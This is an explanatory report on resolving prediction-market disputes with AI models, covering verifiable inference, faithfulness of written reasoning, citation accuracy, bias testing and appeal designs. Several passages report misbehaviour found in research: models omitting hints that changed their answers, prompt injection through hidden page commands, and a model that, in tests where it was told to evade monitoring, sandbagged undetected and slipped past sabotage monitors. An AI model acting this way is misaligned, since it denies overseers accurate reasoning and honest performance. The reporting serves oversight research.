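A blockchain can't rerun a large model to decide who is right. Refereed delegation reduces the dispute to one small calculation that it can check. The operator and the challenger each run the whole computation behind the ruling and record a hash of the intermediate result after every step. They start with the same input and end with different outputs, so their results must first differ at some step.

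The two parties find the first step where their results differ by repeatedly halving the range. If their hashes match at the midpoint, they search the second half. If not, they search the first. A model with 64 layers that writes 1,000 tokens goes through roughly 64,000 steps, counting each layer for each token as one. Sixteen rounds of halving are enough to find the disputed step, and the parties can divide it further if it is still too large. The referee then recalculates only this part, starting from the last result both sides accept, and rules against whoever got it wrong.

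Solberg notes that this method requires repeatable calculations and at least one honest party with the weights. Without repeatability, rounding could give two honest parties different results, and the referee would punish one of them. If no honest party reruns the model, a false result stands. The method doesn't help with closed models, because challengers can't run them.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The processor then signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the program by its hash. If the hash covers the model's weights and prompt as well as the software, the signature shows that this exact combination produced the ruling.

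An attestation doesn't require repeatable results, since nobody has to run the model again. It could also work for a closed model. The provider would publish a hash of its weights when the market opened and show in December that the same weights had given the ruling, without revealing them. But the provider has to agree to this, and a market creator may have little power to demand it.

Traders would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody extracts the signing key, since anyone who had it could sign rulings the model never gave. EigenAI reruns disputed cases on secure hardware, mainly to keep customers' data private. Alves and colleagues don't report how much the hardware slows the model down.

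### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) lets anyone check that a particular set of weights produced a particular text from a particular prompt. The person checking doesn't need the weights or special hardware, and doesn't have to trust the operator. Until recently, generating these proofs took too long to be practical for useful models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation.

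By November 2026, such proofs had become much cheaper. Solberg reports proving a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. For 16,384 tokens, the proof cost 28 cents and took about six and a half minutes, 41 times as long as running the model. Both the time and the cost are trivial for a market with $1 million at stake. One ordinary processor core can check the proof in 40 seconds. These are the developer's own measurements, but he has published the software so others can test them.

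The proof applies to a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. This version's preferred next token differed from the ordinary model's at 13.7 percent of positions in a test text. Converting two newer models lowered their scores on a broad knowledge test by up to 1.6 percentage points. A market using such proofs would have to commit to the whole-number version from the start, and traders would have to test that version too.

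Solberg's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model completely. He describes another system, Anthropic's FlashProve, which keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Its published tests cover only 1,024 tokens at a time, which is too short for a resolver that reads ten articles, and by default each proof covers a single token of the answer. Song claims to prove answers from closed commercial services without changing how they run, but the work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the proof for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds.

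A faster option is to check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records a commitment to a 7-billion-parameter model's whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. The operator then reveals the values along one path through the network. A single check gives less assurance than a full proof because it could miss an error elsewhere.

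For most markets with an open model, publishing everything and letting people rerun the ruling is probably enough. A proof is more useful when a contract has to pay out automatically, or when the losing traders can't run the model themselves. For closed models, secure hardware currently seems more realistic.

### A correct calculation can give a wrong ruling

These methods check whether the model processed its input correctly, but not whether the input was true or the model's conclusion was sound. If an AI had resolved the Myrnohrad market from the falsified map, a valid proof would have confirmed that the model answered Yes when given that map. Kota's three models could likewise have produced valid proofs for their wrong answers about Glen Powell.

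Checking that the promised model ran would not catch prompt injection either, because a model that follows a hidden command in a page has still run as promised. The archive would at least preserve the command for investigators to find. But exact repeatability also makes an attack more reliable if the attacker has rehearsed it.

A proof prevents the operator from substituting another model, editing the answer or secretly changing the prompt. The operator could still run the model several times and publish only the ruling it liked, so the rules have to fix the number of runs and the source of any randomness.

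### A market that outlasts its model

Suppose someone opens a market in January on whether a city's new metro line will open by December 31, and commits to using a particular hosted model to resolve it. Traders test the model and find that it counts a line as open only when the line carries paying passengers. In June, the provider announces that it will withdraw the model on September 30. The replacement also counts a ceremony with invited guests as an opening.

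By then, traders see a 20 percent chance that the metro will carry paying passengers by the deadline, a 50 percent chance that there will only be a ceremony, and a 30 percent chance of neither. A Yes share is worth 20 cents if the old model decides and 70 cents if the replacement does. Choosing the replacement would raise the price by 50 cents without any news about the metro, and whoever made that choice could profit by trading first.

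The platform could cancel the market and refund everyone, but this would take money from traders who had predicted correctly. The original commitment doesn't help either. The blockchain still stores the model's name, but no one can run it. To avoid this, the rules would have to specify the following in January:

1. The exact model version, settings and prompt, the time of the ruling, and the number of runs.
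2. Who collects the evidence, from which sources and up to what time, and where they save it.
3. What counts as the model being unavailable. An official withdrawal would qualify, while an outage of a few hours would only delay the ruling.
4. A backup model with public weights, identified by a hash, with copies stored by several independent parties.
5. How long traders have to demand a rerun, and which model performs it if the original has disappeared by then.

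Traders could then test both models from the first day and estimate how likely each was to decide the market. In the metro example, the creator might notice that the two models give different answers about ceremonies and add a definition of "open" before anyone bets.

The provider might also change the model without changing its name. To detect this, the creator could record the model's answers to 200 test questions in January and ask them again before the ruling. If the model normally changes 4 percent of its answers between runs, about 8 should differ, and the chance of 20 or more differing is below one in a thousand. The rules could treat 20 or more changed answers as a withdrawal of the model and require a switch to the backup. A small change that affected only questions about metro lines would probably pass the test.

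Using the open model from the start would avoid most of these problems. The rulings would not necessarily be less accurate, since the open model DeepSeek V3.1 did about as well as the best closed models in the tests by Wen and colleagues. But a market that runs for several years would still be stuck with its original model, even if much better ones had appeared by the time it closed.

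## Does the written reasoning show why the AI ruled as it did?

A written explanation can show whether a ruling is defensible, but it is a much less reliable guide to why the model made it. A losing trader may want to inspect the evidence the AI used, the argument from the criteria to the ruling, or the process inside the model that produced the ruling. Anyone can check the evidence against the sources and the argument against the criteria without trusting the model. The internal process is harder to inspect, and rerunning the model confirms that it gave the ruling without showing why.

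In the Strategy market, a trader could check the company's filing and the argument about the deadline in a few minutes. But if an AI had ruled No with a well-argued explanation, the trader couldn't have told whether it ruled that way because of the deadline or just because the price had already collapsed.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an answer can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. An explanation can also be convincing but leave out the real cause of the answer.

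### Do the citations support the claims?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, then compared each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. However, the share of claims that the cited pages supported ranged from only 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

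The method may make the citations look worse than they were. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. A language model judged the citations, although the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. Other tests have produced quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, and another in which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

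Even the better figures would be a problem for rulings that depend on several facts. If a ruling makes six factual claims and each independently has a 94 percent chance of being supported by its source, all six are supported 69 percent of the time. At 77 percent per claim, that falls to 21 percent. The ruling may still be correct, but a losing trader would often find an unsupported claim to object to.

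More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues allowed two tool calls (such as a search or a page visit), the sources supported about 80 percent of the claims by both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With up to 150 calls, the figure fell to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and 58 percent for Opus 4.6. A resolver has to search widely to find evidence against its first answer, but it could then write the ruling from a few saved passages.

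Software can check that each quoted sentence appears on the saved page. This check is stricter than the filter in UMA's bot, which only requires a web address, but it doesn't show whether the page is reliable. Models can be poor judges of reliability. According to *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), several Claude models and Qwen3 32B gave more credence to sources that described their methods in the right style, while numbers that made no sense hardly affected their judgments. Letting the models reason before they answered didn't correct this.

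### Planting a cause

To test whether written reasoning reveals what influenced a model's answer, researchers can plant a hint. They ask the same multiple-choice question with and without the hint, which might be a statement that a professor favors answer C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

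In 2025, Anthropic used this method on two reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer key obtained without permission. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer.

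Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
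|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models mentioned least are similar to what a resolver would find online. A resolver reading about Zelensky's suit in June 2025 would have found articles reporting how UMA's voters had ruled in May, and posts in which well-known traders gave their own answers.

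These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's version, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. This is probably because his hints were more explicit and he defined acknowledging them more broadly, though the model may also have changed. A second method of counting raised the average for all 12 models from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. None of these figures apply directly to a resolver, which reads news articles instead of exam questions.

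A trader may also never get to read the full reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of it. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An operator that uses an open model can save the full reasoning with the evidence and publish both.

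### Is leaving something out the same as misleading?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. A model's calculation involves far more than a few paragraphs can describe, so any explanation has to leave things out. To test whether reasoning that omitted the hint still affected the answer, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of such cases in many of their tests, and in up to 60 percent for one small model.

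The models also wrote their reasoning many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 percent for two other small models. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of marks beside the answers, extra attempts made little difference. Someone auditing a resolver could learn more by reading 16 explanations than one, but could still miss the cause.

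The distinction matters less to a losing trader. If the model switched from Yes to No because of a post by a famous trader, an explanation that discusses only the criteria won't help the losing trader find that out, even if every sentence in it is accurate. If the reasoning does mention the market price or a command on a web page, that is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a mention doesn't rule out a problem.

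Newer models may make this kind of audit less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

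These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, an instruction that a market's prompt would not include. OpenAI found no evidence of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and it rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. Still, the company concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

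### Do explanations help readers catch mistakes?

Palod and colleagues showed 125 high school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and math problems, half of them wrong, and paid them for judging correctly which were right. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers:

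| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation arguing for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. For this type of text, the results don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. The arguments for and against seemed best for catching errors, but the groups were small, and even the 11-point difference from the one-sided explanation could be due to chance.

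Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They rated the one-sided explanation most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the AI's actual reasoning least helpful.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict facts such as whether a student had passed a course, with help from GPT-4o. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were no more accurate.

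The opposite happened with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw only the AI's answer overcame its errors 27.5 percent of the time. People who also saw its explanation did so 47.5 percent of the time, and they accepted more of its correct answers. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, whereas nobody can verify from a student's file why the student failed. A prediction-market ruling is closer to an LSAT question if it quotes the criteria and the evidence.

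People look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two source documents. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and that people often used them to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. By contrast, when Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) added ordinary links to a chatbot's answers in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, participants checked a link for fewer than 10 percent of the answers. Adding links still raised trust in the answers, even when the researchers had picked the links at random.

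Those participants had no money at stake, and a trader facing a loss would presumably check more. But most traders won't study most rulings, so a platform should put the relevant passage next to each claim. It could also test its explanations by showing people a mix of right and wrong rulings and counting how many they judge correctly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) treats this as a separate measure of model quality, since a model can be accurate and still give explanations that don't help anyone spot its errors.

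### What would a contestable ruling contain?

Suppose a market asks whether Ana Korth, finance minister of the fictional country of Velmar, will resign by March 31. The criteria say: "Yes if Korth resigns as finance minister by 11:59 p.m. on March 31, according to the official gazette or credible reporting." She hands in her resignation on March 30. The prime minister accepts it on April 2, she leaves office that day, and the gazette publishes the news on April 3.

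An AI might rule Yes and explain that "credible sources confirm that Korth resigned before the deadline." This sounds reasonable but hides the decision that mattered, which was whether a minister resigns when she submits the letter or when it takes effect. A contestable ruling would go through the criteria one at a time:

| Criterion | Passage relied on | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Korth resigns as finance minister | Her letter on the ministry's website: "I hereby resign as minister of finance." | Met, if submitting the letter counts |
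| By 11:59 p.m. on March 31 | The ministry's page, archived on March 30 at 6:10 p.m. | Met on the same reading |
| The gazette or credible reporting confirms it | Two national newspapers on March 31, and the gazette on April 3 | Met |

It would then add:

- **The reading chosen.** Korth resigned when she submitted the letter, because the criteria mention neither the prime minister's acceptance nor her departure from office. If a resignation counts only once it takes effect, the answer is No.
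- **The evidence against.** The gazette gives April 2 as the end of her term. One newspaper reported on March 31 that the prime minister had asked her to stay.
- **What would change the result.** The answer would be No if Korth withdrew the letter before the deadline. A law under which a minister's resignation has no effect until the prime minister accepts it would be a strong argument for the other reading.

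A trader who bet on No can dispute the reading, look for the law or show that the archived page is false, without guessing what the ruling rests on. This is useful even if the model wrote the explanation after something else had determined its answer. The list of evidence against the ruling is probably the weakest part, because a model may include only objections that are easy to answer. A separate critic model could write that part.

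### Testing a ruling by changing the question

A trader can look for a cause that the explanation doesn't reveal by changing the case and seeing whether the ruling changes. This requires a way to submit questions to the model, but no access to its weights. In the Korth market, the trader would replace the names of the minister, her party and the country throughout the saved evidence, and leave the dates and other wording alone. Since none of those names matters under the criteria, the ruling should stay the same.

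Legal researchers have already built such tests. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varied details in case files that should not affect a verdict, such as the judge's religion or savings. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used 500 court cases and presented the strongest arguments for each side equally well. It also changed the names, because models had probably read the original decisions. Changing the names would help with prediction-market disputes for the same reason.

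A tester can also reverse the question. A model that answers Yes to "Did Korth resign by March 31?" should answer No to "Did March 31 pass without Korth resigning?" If a model answers No to both, it may be defaulting to No whenever the evidence isn't explicit. The Medicaid case suggests that Kota's three models may have had this tendency.

One changed answer proves little, because some models give different answers to the same question. The tester has to run each version many times, or test many cases and count which way the answers change. Suppose each of 200 cases has two versions, one naming a minister from the governing party and the other naming a minister from the opposition, and the ruling differs in 24 cases. If party made no difference, about half of the changes should go each way. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time.

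In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions about job, loan and university applications. In one test, they changed a sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, although their finances were identical. When the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time.

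A bias of this size would be almost impossible to prove from a single ruling, so the platform or an independent tester has to look for it across many cases. These tests also can't detect when a model misreads a rule the same way every time.

### Is a public argument enough?

UMA argues that an AI's answer becomes trustworthy when anyone can question it and people decide the dispute. On this view, a ruling should stand if its sources are genuine, its argument follows from the criteria, and nobody can rebut it, regardless of what happened inside the model. UMA's voters don't have to give reasons for their answers, so a published argument would give losing traders more to challenge than they have now.

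Checking the written reasoning for bias works well when the evidence and criteria support only one answer, because a biased model would have to make an error that somebody could find. It works less well when two answers are defensible. In the loan tests, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version of an application and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other, and a loan officer could reasonably have written either explanation.

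The Korth market has the same problem, since a resolver could defend either meaning of "resign". If it counted the resignation letter for ministers of one party and the departure from office for ministers of the other, it might still be able to defend each ruling against every objection. Somebody would detect the bias only by comparing the rulings or swapping the parties' names.

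## How can a losing party appeal against an AI ruling?

A trader who finds a flaw in an AI's ruling could appeal to people, to more AI models, or to a panel of both. The systems designed so far let anyone appeal, even someone with no bet on the market, and require no particular grounds. Whoever hears the appeal usually decides the whole question again.

### AI proposes and people decide

UMA designed its bot for a system in which AI proposes answers and people settle disputes. Under Polymarket's current terms, a losing trader would have two hours to dispute the bot's answer by posting a $750 bond. A second dispute would send the market to UMA's token holders for a final vote.

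In June 2025, UMA reported that 98.2 percent of proposals had gone through without a dispute, and presented this as the track record of its human participants. But an undisputed answer can still be wrong. Suppose an AI with a 5 percent error rate made all the proposals, and people still disputed only 1.8 percent of them. Even if every dispute corrected an error, 3.2 percent of rulings would be wrong. Disputes would presumably increase, but only if more people were checking the proposals.

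Wen and colleagues suggest using AI later in the process, once a dispute has begun, to interpret the evidence and help the people who vote. This would help with the hardest cases but would not correct errors that nobody disputes.

### AI rules and people hear appeals

An operator could instead let an AI give the ruling and send appeals to a human jury. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a jury system for the Solana blockchain that could hear these appeals. The system includes no AI, but any program can file a question with it.

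Schuh's worked example is a dispute over whether a freelancer earned a 2,000 USDC payment. Whoever files the dispute pays 20 USDC. The system draws three jurors at random, with better odds for people who have committed more money, and an operator sends each juror the evidence. The jurors vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which all count equally. Anyone can then appeal to a panel of seven within 72 hours, and further appeals go to panels of 15 and 31. If nobody appeals, the case takes about four days and the filer gets 5 USDC back.

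A losing party could appeal an AI's ruling to the three-person panel. At the example's rate of 5 USDC per juror, fees for all four panels would total 280 USDC, and each appeal after the first panel would also require a bond and a contribution to a reward for successful appellants. That is affordable for a trader who stands to lose thousands of dollars, though several rounds could take two weeks or more.

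Larger panels are more accurate only if jurors are right more than half the time. If each juror has a 60 percent chance of being right and they err independently, a panel of three is right 65 percent of the time and a panel of 31 about 87 percent. If each has a 40 percent chance, perhaps because the evidence is misleading, the larger panel is right only 13 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the smaller one. If jurors had all relied on the false map of Myrnohrad, an appeal to a larger panel could have made a wrong ruling more likely.

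### AI rules and more AI hears appeals

GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses AI at both stages. Its validators, the computers that check transactions, each run a language model. According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, the network picks five validators at random and makes one the leader. The leader proposes a result, and the others do the same task with their own models. They then vote on whether their results are equivalent to the leader's, using a test that the contract's developer wrote. For a prediction market, the test could require the same outcome.

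Once a majority of validators agrees on a result, it becomes provisional, and anyone can post a bond to appeal. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, a new group of validators first decides whether to reopen the case. If it reopens the case, a new leader proposes a result and everyone votes on it, including the original validators. Each further appeal doubles the panel, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant gets a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond.

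Keeping the original validators on the panel makes a reversal harder. If the enlarged panel has 11 members and the original five all stick to the same wrong answer, all six newcomers would have to reject it.

GenLayer justifies its larger panels with Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that validators err independently. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kota's three models, five validators would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and 23 to about 1.6. More validators would still help against random slips or a bribed operator, but they would help little when the models misread a rule in the same way.

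Speed and cost are the main attractions. GenLayer claims that its rulings take less than an hour and typically cost less than a dollar, compared with up to 98 hours and $4,000 to $100,000 for an UMA dispute. It doesn't explain its figures for UMA, and the costs are far above the $750 bond on Polymarket. In *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, GenLayer cofounder Albert Castellana says an average case takes about 100 seconds and the result becomes final after 30 minutes if nobody appeals.

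These descriptions of how the network should perform don't show how often an appeal has corrected a mistake. In January 2026, GenLayer announced a test network as a step toward a full launch. In July, 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between AI agents that trade on behalf of people or businesses, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

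### People and AI on the same panel

Kleros, a jury system on Ethereum, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. Its Automated Curation Court has rules and fees adapted for AI agents that act as jurors. Kleros has also had language models rule on past and current cases and compared their rulings with those of its human jurors. Kleros doesn't mention a panel where people and AI vote together in its account of this work, so such a panel seems to be only an idea for now.

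Three members of Kleros describe one such comparison in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They gave AI models 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, with the same instructions as the human jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' total.

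The newer Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. In the other 11, the ruling changed ten times from the customer to Lemon and once from Lemon to the customer, a split that would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. In one case, Lemon had no evidence that a customer had authorized a $60 charge on a card unused since 2022. The older model ruled for the customer, but the newer one ruled that the customer still had to prove fraud.

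A platform that knows about such tendencies can choose the model that favors it. The Kleros team therefore suggests letting parties challenge a model before it rules, much as they can challenge an arbitrator. The team also proposes panels of several models, perhaps dozens, to average out individual leanings.

Taking a majority vote of the three models wouldn't have helped much here. The published counts imply that the majority would have ruled for the customer in only four to seven cases. If the human jurors were right, this panel would have done worse than Opus 4.7 alone. But the jurors may have been too generous to customers, and the experiment had no independent answer to check their rulings against.

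The ratio of people to models would matter a lot on a mixed panel. A person sitting with the two versions of Claude would have had the deciding vote in only 11 of the 99 cases. With two people and one model, the model would decide whenever the people disagreed. Jurors in systems like these are also hard to identify, so some votes counted as human may already come from a chatbot.

The table compares the terms of the four designs. None of them requires the appellant to show a particular kind of error.

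| Design | Who can appeal | Cost | Time limit | When the ruling is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes, people decide (UMA, on Polymarket's terms) | Anyone | $750 bond | Two hours | After the window or the token vote |
| AI rules, people hear appeals (using Schuh's jury) | Anyone | 20 USDC for the first panel, more for later ones | 72 hours in Schuh's example | After a window with no appeal, or the panel of 31 |
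| AI rules, more AI hears appeals (GenLayer) | Anyone | A bond and processing fees | About 30 minutes | After a window with no appeal, or the last round |
| People and AI sit together (if Kleros's usual rules applied) | Anyone | Juror fees, usually from both sides | Not yet defined | After the last appeal |

### How many wrong rulings would survive?

To illustrate how much appeals can correct, suppose an AI gives 10,000 rulings and gets 500 (5 percent) wrong. People appeal against 80 percent of the wrong rulings and 1 percent of the correct ones, and the appeal body gets 10 percent of its cases wrong.

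Nobody appeals against 100 of the wrong rulings, so they stand. The appeal body hears the other 400 and corrects 360, leaving 40 wrong. It also hears appeals against 95 correct rulings and wrongly overturns about ten. In total, about 150 rulings, or 1.5 percent, end up wrong.

To try other assumptions, write *e* for the AI's error rate, *a* for the share of wrong rulings that people appeal, *c* for the share of correct rulings they appeal, and *d* for the appeal body's error rate. The share of rulings that end up wrong is

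*e* × (1 − *a*) + *e* × *a* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *c* × *d*

Now suppose that another AI model decides the appeals. In Kota's study, Llama was wrong on 77 percent of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. If the second model repeats 77 percent of the first one's errors and also errs in 10 percent of appeals against correct rulings, 4.2 percent of rulings end up wrong, only slightly less than the original 5 percent.

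These are the results of changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Rulings that end up wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| The appeal body never errs | 1.0% |
| People appeal 95% of wrong rulings | 0.8% |
| People appeal 20% of wrong rulings | 4.2% |
| People appeal 20% of correct rulings | 3.3% |
| Another model hears appeals and repeats 77% of errors | 4.2% |

In this example, getting more wrong rulings appealed would help more than making the appeal body perfect. An accurate human jury that reviews only a fifth of the errors does no better than a second model that reviews most of them. The table also shows why a system needs some cost to deter hopeless appeals, since each one could overturn a correct ruling.

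The 10 percent error rate may be too low, because people appeal hard cases more often than easy ones. UMA's voters ruled Yes in the market on the Ukrainian minerals deal a month before the governments signed an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with UMA's claim that its voters "always converge on the truth".

### Who can afford to appeal?

A bond can shut out people who are right but have little money at stake. Suppose a wrong ruling costs 200 traders $50 each. Together they lose $10,000, but no individual has a good reason to risk a $750 bond. If one of them appeals and wins, the other 199 get their money back without posting a bond, so each has an incentive to wait for someone else to appeal.

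The parties could appeal if each put up $3.75. Kleros makes this easier by letting outsiders fund an appeal and share in the reward if it succeeds. It asks both sides to contribute, including the winner of the previous round, so that it can pay the jurors and reimburse the eventual winner. Kleros acknowledges the criticism that this favors a much richer party. Outside funding helps if strangers can tell that the poorer party is right, but they will be less willing to pay when a case could go either way.

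Each appeal also costs more than the last. In notes on Kleros, Nethermind explains that the number of jurors grows exponentially, and the fees with it, so most parties will appeal rarely or only a few times. The possibility of a large jury still protects against bribery, because an attacker must plan for an opponent who keeps appealing.

On GenLayer, an appeal may fail because nobody has paid enough for the computing. The user can include this money in the original transaction, and anyone can add more later. Contract developers can also set a minimum in advance. A prediction market could collect the money from every trader as a small fee, so that a losing trader would have to pay only the bond to appeal.

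A bond is also supposed to attract independent watchers, but it may not if the AI is accurate. Suppose checking a ruling costs $4, the top of the range that Liu and colleagues assume, and a watcher earns $375 for catching an error, which is half of Polymarket's bond. If the AI errs in 5 percent of cases, the watcher spends about $80 to find each error and makes a good profit. If it errs in 0.5 percent, finding each error costs about $800, which is more than the watcher earns.

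Checking an AI's rulings stops being profitable when its error rate falls below about 1.1 percent, even for someone who spots every error, is always the first to dispute it and always wins. Below that rate, only traders with enough money on the losing side have a reason to check. A platform can't assume that people still check a reliable AI's rulings just because they did when it made more mistakes.

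The problem is worst in small markets, which may have no such trader. The platform could pay people to check a random sample of undisputed rulings, or all of them. At $4 each, checking the 2.37 million Polymarket markets that Fan and colleagues counted would have cost about $9.5 million, less than 0.01 percent of the amount traded. That is a small expense for a large platform, but the reviewers would have to check thousands of markets a day.

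### Review without a request

Some dispute systems review a decision without waiting for a losing party to pay for an appeal. The committees that decide whether a company or country has defaulted on its debt can send a question to external reviewers when their members are split. Outside review is useful because committee members are large market participants and may have money on the outcome. According to a16z crypto, critics have accused these committees of opacity, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions, and the derivatives industry's trade body openly acknowledged the difficulties in a 2024 review.

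An AI system could follow the same rule by sending every split vote among several models to a person. But this would miss many errors. In Kota's voting experiment, all three models agreed on 114 of the 203 questions that the majority got wrong. Losing traders would still need a way to appeal against unanimous rulings.

In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes between companies, introduced an AI arbitrator that assesses claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews every case and approves or revises the draft. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, reported in early 2026 that the system covered only construction cases argued entirely on documents, with no more than $25,000 in dispute.

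The two parties also have a chance to correct the AI before it decides. In the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, says the system restates their claims to them, which can make the process fairer and the outcome easier to accept. A prediction market could likewise publish the AI's summary of each side's argument before the AI rules. In the Strategy market, Yes holders could then have checked whether the summary included the possibility that the deadline applied to the sale and not to its confirmation.

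The association planned to extend its system in 2026 to other industries and to larger or more complex disputes, according to the law firm Travers Smith. It is unclear how far the expansion has gone. There appear to be no published results on how often the human arbitrators change a draft or how often the final awards are wrong.

### Do human reviewers defer to the AI?

A human review is useful only if the reviewer is willing and able to reject the AI's answer. Travers Smith lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, among the concerns parties may have about the AI arbitrator. A low revision rate wouldn't resolve this concern, because if arbitrators changed only 3 percent of drafts, the AI might be excellent or the arbitrators might be approving its mistakes.

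No published experiment appears to have tested whether jurors or arbitrators defer to an AI when they review its ruling in a market or contract dispute. Experiments on other tasks give reason for concern. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, explanations made people follow the AI more often even when it was wrong. On questions from the US law school admission test, explanations did help people catch the AI's errors, but people still overcame only 47.5 percent of them, compared with 27.5 percent when they saw the answer alone.

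If an appeal body corrected only 47.5 percent of the errors it reviewed, 3.2 percent of rulings in the earlier example would end up wrong instead of 1.5 percent. If it corrected 27.5 percent, 4.0 percent would end up wrong, almost as many as with a second AI model. These comparisons are rough. The participants weren't arbitrators, and they probably missed some errors because the questions were difficult rather than because they deferred to the AI.

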